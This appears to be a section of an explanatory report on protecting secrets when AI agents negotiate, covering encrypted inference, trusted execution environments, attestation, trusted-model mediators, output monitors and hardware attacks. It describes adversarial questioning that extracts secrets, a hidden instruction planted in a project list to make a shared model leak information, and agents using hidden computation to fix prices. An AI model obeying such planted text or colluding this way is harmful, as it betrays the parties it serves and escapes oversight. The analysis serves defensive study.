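$$\Pr[M(x)=s]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=s].$$

Suppose the agreed amount is 10 and the firms choose ε so that the factor is 2. If the first firm thought the other's costs were equally likely to be 20 or 30, seeing the noisy total can shift those odds to at most 2 to 1 either way. One standard kind of noise that achieves this is off by about 14 on average, which is a large error in a total of 65. With 1,000 firms whose costs average 30, the same noise would change the total by about 0.05%.

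The noise must come from the joint computation, because a firm that knew the noise could subtract it. Repeated announcements weaken the protection even if each uses fresh noise, since the odds can reach 4 to 1 after two announcements and 8 to 1 after three. Noise also does little for a party that must know whether its counterpart can pay exactly 50. And it doesn't prevent a firm with low costs from proving its exact figure separately, which would make the other firm's silence informative again.

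## Can secure hardware or a trusted model replace the mediator between AI agents?

In principle, cryptography could provide the secure box in which DiGiovanni and Clifton would let AI agents inspect each other. The main obstacle is speed, because a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes, and cryptography makes each one slower.

### The price of running a language model in secret

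One method is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't decrypt. With the encryption scheme from the list protocol for Chicken, a server can already add two hidden bits without reading either, by multiplying their encrypted forms. Let C stand for 0 and D for 1, with 21 as the key. Multiplying an encrypted C, 4, by an encrypted D, 17, gives 68, or 5 after wrapping round at 21, which is an encrypted D. Multiplying two encrypted Ds, 5 and 17, gives 85, or 1 after wrapping round, which is an encrypted C, because 1 + 1 wraps round to 0 when adding bits. A fully homomorphic scheme can multiply hidden numbers as well as add them, which is enough for any computation.

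*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used such a scheme to run Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. Eight graphics processors (GPUs) took 43 seconds to read the prompt and produce the first token of a reply. Without encryption, one GPU does the same work in 0.02 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reached 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of another type and 85.3 seconds on one.

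Writing the rest of the reply takes longer. *Cachemir* (2026) reports that the same model takes less than 100 seconds to produce each further token. At 100 seconds a token, a negotiation of 2,000 tokens would take more than two days. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each token under encryption, so the customer can stay offline until the reply is complete. The system takes 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019.

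The other method is secure multiparty computation, in which two or three servers hold random shares of the prompt. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters, and it took about 5 minutes per token. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a two-server system that takes 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. It also uses up 160 GB of key material, which a dealer must prepare beforehand.

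| System | Method | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, one GPU | None | Read 128 tokens | 0.02 seconds |
| Cerium, eight GPUs | Encryption | Read 128 tokens | 43 seconds |
| TurboFHE, eight GPUs | Encryption | Read 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds |
| Cachemir | Encryption | Write one token | Under 100 seconds |
| PUMA | Three servers with shares | Write one token | About 5 minutes |
| FuseFSS | Two servers with shares | Read 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds, plus preparation |

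All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, but even the fastest encrypted run uses eight times as many GPUs and takes about a thousand times as long as the ordinary run.

### Where the time goes

Jayashankar and colleagues explain that their encryption scheme can only add, multiply and rotate lists of numbers. A language model also needs operations such as exponentials and divisions, so the programmer has to replace each of these with a polynomial that approximates it. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with bootstrapping, a procedure that takes a lot of computation.

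Reading the 128-token prompt takes 5,890 of these refreshes. At 14.5 milliseconds each on a single GPU, they would account for about 85 of the total 241 seconds. The ordinary model fits into about 16 GB of memory, but encoding its weights for encrypted arithmetic expands them to 112 TB, which Jayashankar and colleagues compressed to 982 GB.

Servers that hold shares can add without sending messages, as in the earlier sum protocol, but other steps are harder. Suppose two servers need to know whether a hidden number is below 8, and arithmetic wraps round at 16. The number is 5, and the dealer picks a random mask, 9. The servers hold both numbers only as shares, so they can add them and reveal the sum, 14, without revealing the 5. Adding the mask turns the numbers from 0 to 7 into 9 to 15 and 0. The dealer hides this shifted range in two keys, one for each server. Each server applies its key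 to 14 and gets a share of the answer (yes), but learns neither the range nor the answer.

If the servers reused a mask, the difference between the two sums would reveal the difference between the hidden numbers. Each step therefore needs fresh keys, and a language model has so many steps that the keys for 64 tokens fill 160 GB. Distance also adds delay. For BERT-base, a small language model, *FuseFSS* reports 1.1 seconds in the test set-up and projects 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection.

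These systems also assume fairly well-behaved servers. The two servers in *FuseFSS* have to follow the protocol and not pool their shares. In the encrypted systems, a server can't read the prompt but could return a wrong result, and proving the result correct would add the overhead of proofs about neural networks. With two agents, whoever can decrypt the data could read both sides' secrets, so the owners would have to split the key between them, which takes a more elaborate scheme than the ones in the table.

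### How a chip vouches for a program

Secure hardware is much faster than cryptography. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer chip that isolates a running program from everything else on the machine, including software the machine's owner controls. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks in which running a model inside a TEE adds less than 7% overhead.

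The owner of an agent can't see inside the chip, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. The process has five steps:

1. The chip loads the program into protected memory and computes a hash of it.
2. The agent's owner sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
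4. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to.
5. The owner encrypts its secrets so that only the attested program can read them.

As in the broker's audit, the random number prevents an old statement from being reused. Changing even one character of the program would change the hash. A valid attestation shows that the agreed program is running, but not that the program is safe. The owner, or someone it trusts, still has to read the code and check that it doesn't leak secrets. The owner also has to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips.

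### A non-disclosure agreement that deletes the evidence

An investor won't pay an inventor without seeing the invention, but once he has seen it, he no longer needs to pay. Economists have discussed this problem since the 1950s. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and then waited decades for the official reward.

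In their model, the invention is worth ω if the investor backs it, but the inventor could earn only a fraction *a* of that on her own. If she discloses the invention, the investor takes it without paying, so she keeps it secret. If ω is 100 and *a* is 0.4, the inventor gets 40, the investor gets 0, and the other 60 is lost.

Now each side sends an AI agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over the price. If they agree, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes the whole session, so the investor learns nothing that he could use. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. The inventor gets what she could have earned alone plus half the gain, and the price is

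$$P=a\omega+\tfrac12(\omega-a\omega)=\frac{1+a}{2}\,\omega.$$

In the example, the inventor gets 70 and the investor keeps 30. Both do better than without the TEE.

The theory of conditional disclosure relies on devices that carry out their promises, and here the TEE enforces one promise, to forget. The owners could use zero-knowledge proofs instead, but Stephenson and colleagues point out that a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, and receive an elephant, which meets both requirements. An agent that sees the item itself can tell what else to check.

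The agents may also make mistakes. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the fair price is 60% of the value, and the investor's agent misses that price by a random amount. Stephenson and colleagues let the inventor's agent reject any offer below the fair price and cap the investor's payment at 60. The investor then breaks even on average with errors of up to 60 in either direction, compared with 40 without the cap. They take this as evidence that the arrangement is robust, but half of the worthwhile deals fail because the offers are below the fair price.

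### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

Someone who breaks into a TEE could steal the invention. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the invention into shares held by TEEs from several providers, so that reconstructing it takes k shares. Let p be the chance that any one breach is detected, and C the penalty that each provider then pays.

If the breaches come to light independently, all k go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Each of the k colluders then gains an equal part of the invention's value, ω/k. Otherwise each pays C. Stealing doesn't pay if

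$$(1-p)^k\,\frac{\omega}{k}\;\le\;\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)\,C,$$

which means that the value must not exceed

$$\omega_{\max}=k\,C\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}.$$

Suppose p is 0.5, k is 3 and the penalty is 10 million. The probability that all three breaches go undetected is 1/8, and the probability that at least one is detected is 7/8. The limit is 3 × 10 million × (7/8 ÷ 1/8), or 210 million. With a single TEE, the limit would be 10 million.

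The paper gives this limit correctly but derives it from an inequality that would put it at about 4.3 million, a fiftieth of the right figure. The inequality uses pᵏ as the chance of getting caught, but pᵏ is the chance that all three breaches are discovered. One discovered breach is enough to expose the theft, so the calculation has to start from the chance that none is discovered.

An inventor whose secret is worth more than the limit can disclose only part of it. If the invention is worth 300 million and the limit is 210 million, she can sell the protected part for 147 million and earn 36 million from the rest. Her total of 183 million is more than the 120 million she could earn alone. This assumes that the invention divides neatly, which a single formula or design might not.

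Stephenson and colleagues also make a rough estimate for real providers. They assume a 0.5% chance that a single breach is discovered and a penalty of $7.5 billion, their guess at the value of a provider's confidential-computing business. They also assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance of catching three providers to 4.4%. These assumptions give a limit of about $1 billion. If the breaches were discovered independently, as in the formula above, the limit would be about $340 million.

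Splitting the invention into shares protects it while it is stored, but these figures don't account for the investor's agent having to read it to judge it. If a single TEE reassembles the shares, an attacker who breaks into that TEE can get the whole invention. The agents could instead run on the shares using secure multiparty computation, but that brings back the delays that hardware was meant to avoid.

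### Would the agents believe that they are safe?

The model assumes that the inventor's agent discloses everything once it is safe to do so. But a language model can't observe the machine it runs on, so its only evidence about that machine is what appears in its prompt or comes back from its tools. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how models respond to such evidence.

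Ten language models each played the inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about each of ten inventions under four conditions. Each case was run five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

| Evidence given to the model | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No claim of security | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is running in a TEE | 0.445 |
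| The statement and a passing attestation | 0.468 |
| The statement and a failing attestation | 0.091 |

A claim of security without proof raised disclosure by almost half. A passing attestation added only 0.023 more. A failing attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, by between 40% and 99%, and average disclosure fell below its level when no claim of security was made.

A passing attestation had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each disclosed about 71% less than when they were given only the statement. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

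None of the runs took place in a real TEE, and the attestation was just a tool that returned "true" or "false". Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't undermine a study of how models respond to evidence. But anyone who can put a false statement in a prompt can also supply a tool that always returns "true", so a model that gives the result little weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. A real attestation comes with a signature, which the inventor's ordinary software could check before it hands over the secret and instructs the agent to disclose it. If the agent follows that instruction, the model no longer decides whether to disclose.

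In an earlier trial that also went against expectations, Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. In one version, the players could discuss secret pacts under the same rule as the inventor and investor, so nothing would leak if they failed to agree. These players sent fewer messages, acted more selfishly and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although the rule should have made alliances easier. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't understand that they were protected, but the trial doesn't rule out other causes.

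### A language model as the trusted party

In the inventor's case, each side has its own agent. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two sides instead share one model, which would replace the mediator. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, the inputs it will accept and the outputs it may give. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, the model would receive two whole numbers and could answer only "first" or "second".

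Secure multiparty computation solves that problem well. A shared model is more useful when nobody can write the question as a circuit. For instance, two research groups may want to know whether they are working on the same problem without revealing their projects. Each could submit a list of projects in ordinary language, and the model would answer yes or no. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator asks whether a company stores personal data unsafely, and the model examines the company's code without showing it to the regulator.

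Shumailov and colleagues list three properties that the arrangement needs:

- The model must be stateless, so it keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- The system must control where information can flow, and the parties must be able to verify that it uses the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- The model must be capable of the task and do it as the parties expect.

A TEE can provide much of the first two properties, and attestation lets the parties check this. But they need to know what the attested hash refers to, which in practice restricts them to models with published weights. The parties have nothing like a signature with which to check the third property. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. This is partly because a question in ordinary language may have no exact mathematical meaning, so there is nothing precise to prove.

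In a small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to judge whether the points of a network had been coloured so that no two linked points matched. It was right only 35% of the time on 1,000 random networks. That model is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. Models also wrote correct code for the check more often than they did the check correctly themselves, and this finding is more likely to last. A shared model could therefore turn a vague question into an exact program, and ordinary computing or cryptography could run that program.

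### Guarding what the model says

A TEE stops outsiders from reading the model's memory, but the model can still reveal a secret in its answer. In September 2026, Duddu and He built a version of the shared model designed to prevent this. In one of their tests, a party submits a private document and other parties ask questions about it. The names, places and dates in the document are secret, but the answers to ordinary questions are not.

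Their system has two defences. They first train the model to withhold the secrets even when someone disturbs its internal activity in the way most likely to make it leak. A second model then checks every answer and rewrites any that reveals a secret, even in a paraphrase. The table shows the share of answers that revealed a secret under hostile questioning.

| Model | No defence | After training | Training and monitoring |
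|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

The defended models answered the ordinary questions almost as well as before, but their scores on unrelated tests of general knowledge fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Training also made gemma-2-9b more likely to reproduce secrets word for word when questioners asked it to describe or spell them out instead of stating them. The rate rose from 22% to 33% of answers, but monitoring reduced it to 5%.

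Monitoring accounts for most of the extra time. A model takes 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question, the monitor takes 8.6 seconds to check the answer, and a rewrite takes 29.4 seconds. Attestation adds about 0.1%. The system signs the hashes of the model, the inputs and the answer, so each party can confirm which model handled its data. It also pads every answer to a fixed length before release, because the time a model takes would otherwise reveal how much it wrote.

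Searching a private database adds more overhead. If the program read only the relevant records, the machine's owner could see which ones it had fetched. Duddu and He therefore have the model read every record for each batch of questions. This reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. The overhead rose from 233% with 10 records to 2,567% with 80.

### Why a small leak matters

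Leaking a secret in 3% of answers is a good result for a language model, but that rate is too high for a cryptographic protocol. If each of 50 hostile questions had an independent 3% chance of success, an opponent would have a 78% chance of extracting a secret. Cryptographers choose a key length that keeps an attacker's chance of success negligible after any feasible number of attempts. Language models have no equivalent setting, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions.

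The true leak rate may also be higher. Software identified the secrets in the documents, and Duddu and He point out that the test can't detect leaks of any secrets the software missed. The judge that looked for paraphrased secrets was another copy of the monitoring model, Qwen3-8B, so both could miss the same disguised secret.

Limiting the output is a stronger defence because it doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. A model that can answer only yes or no reveals at most one bit each time, but that bit may answer a question the other side never agreed to. For example, one research group could hide a sentence in its project list telling the model to say yes if the other list mentions a particular protein. If the model followed this instruction, the group would learn whether the protein was on the other list. The attestation would still be valid, since the agreed model did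 process both lists.

Publishing the weights makes such attacks easier to prepare, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test hidden instructions in private until one works. Both sides want to inspect the model before they trust it, but Shumailov and colleagues note that this risk may lead them to prefer a model that isn't public, which would be harder to verify.

A model can also make honest mistakes. Nobody outside the TEE can see its reasoning, and if it deletes its records, the losing side has no evidence to show a court. The same secrecy would protect two companies whose agents used the TEE to fix prices. *FuseFSS* raises the related concern that private inference in general makes it harder for a model's provider to notice misuse.

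### Attacks on the hardware itself

All these designs depend on the chip keeping data secret. Duddu and He do not analyze side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Shumailov and colleagues add that two widely used Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and H200, did not keep data confidential within their own memory, so anyone running a model on them had to isolate the machine by other means.

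Since 2025, university researchers have published several attacks that require physical access to the machine. The processor encrypts data it stores in the server's separate memory modules, but in the affected systems the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who fits a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module can look for repeated encrypted values and work out what they represent. The researchers built such boards for less than $1,000 and in some cases recovered the secret keys that sign attestations.

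Anyone with such a key can run an altered program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that it is the agreed program running in a genuine TEE. All the checks in the five steps would pass, and the agents' owners would send their secrets to the attacker.

Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that they had not designed these products to withstand attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents a server and mainly fears hackers, but less reassuring for an inventor if the investor owns the machine. The two sides could use a data centre that neither controls, and Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding a "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access. The inventor and investor would then have to trust the data centre's staff not to tamper with the machine, much as they would have trusted a mediator to keep their information private.

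They would also have to trust the manufacturer, which issues the certificates behind every attestation and could certify a fake chip. Spreading the secret across chips from different manufacturers would help only if the chips didn't share a weakness.

The physical attacks can also lower the limit on how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. Stephenson and colleagues include a chance of discovery, p, in their formula because they expect a break-in to leave traces. But a machine's owner who records its memory traffic in a private building may leave none. If a breach cannot be discovered, p is zero, so the limit is also zero, however large the penalty.
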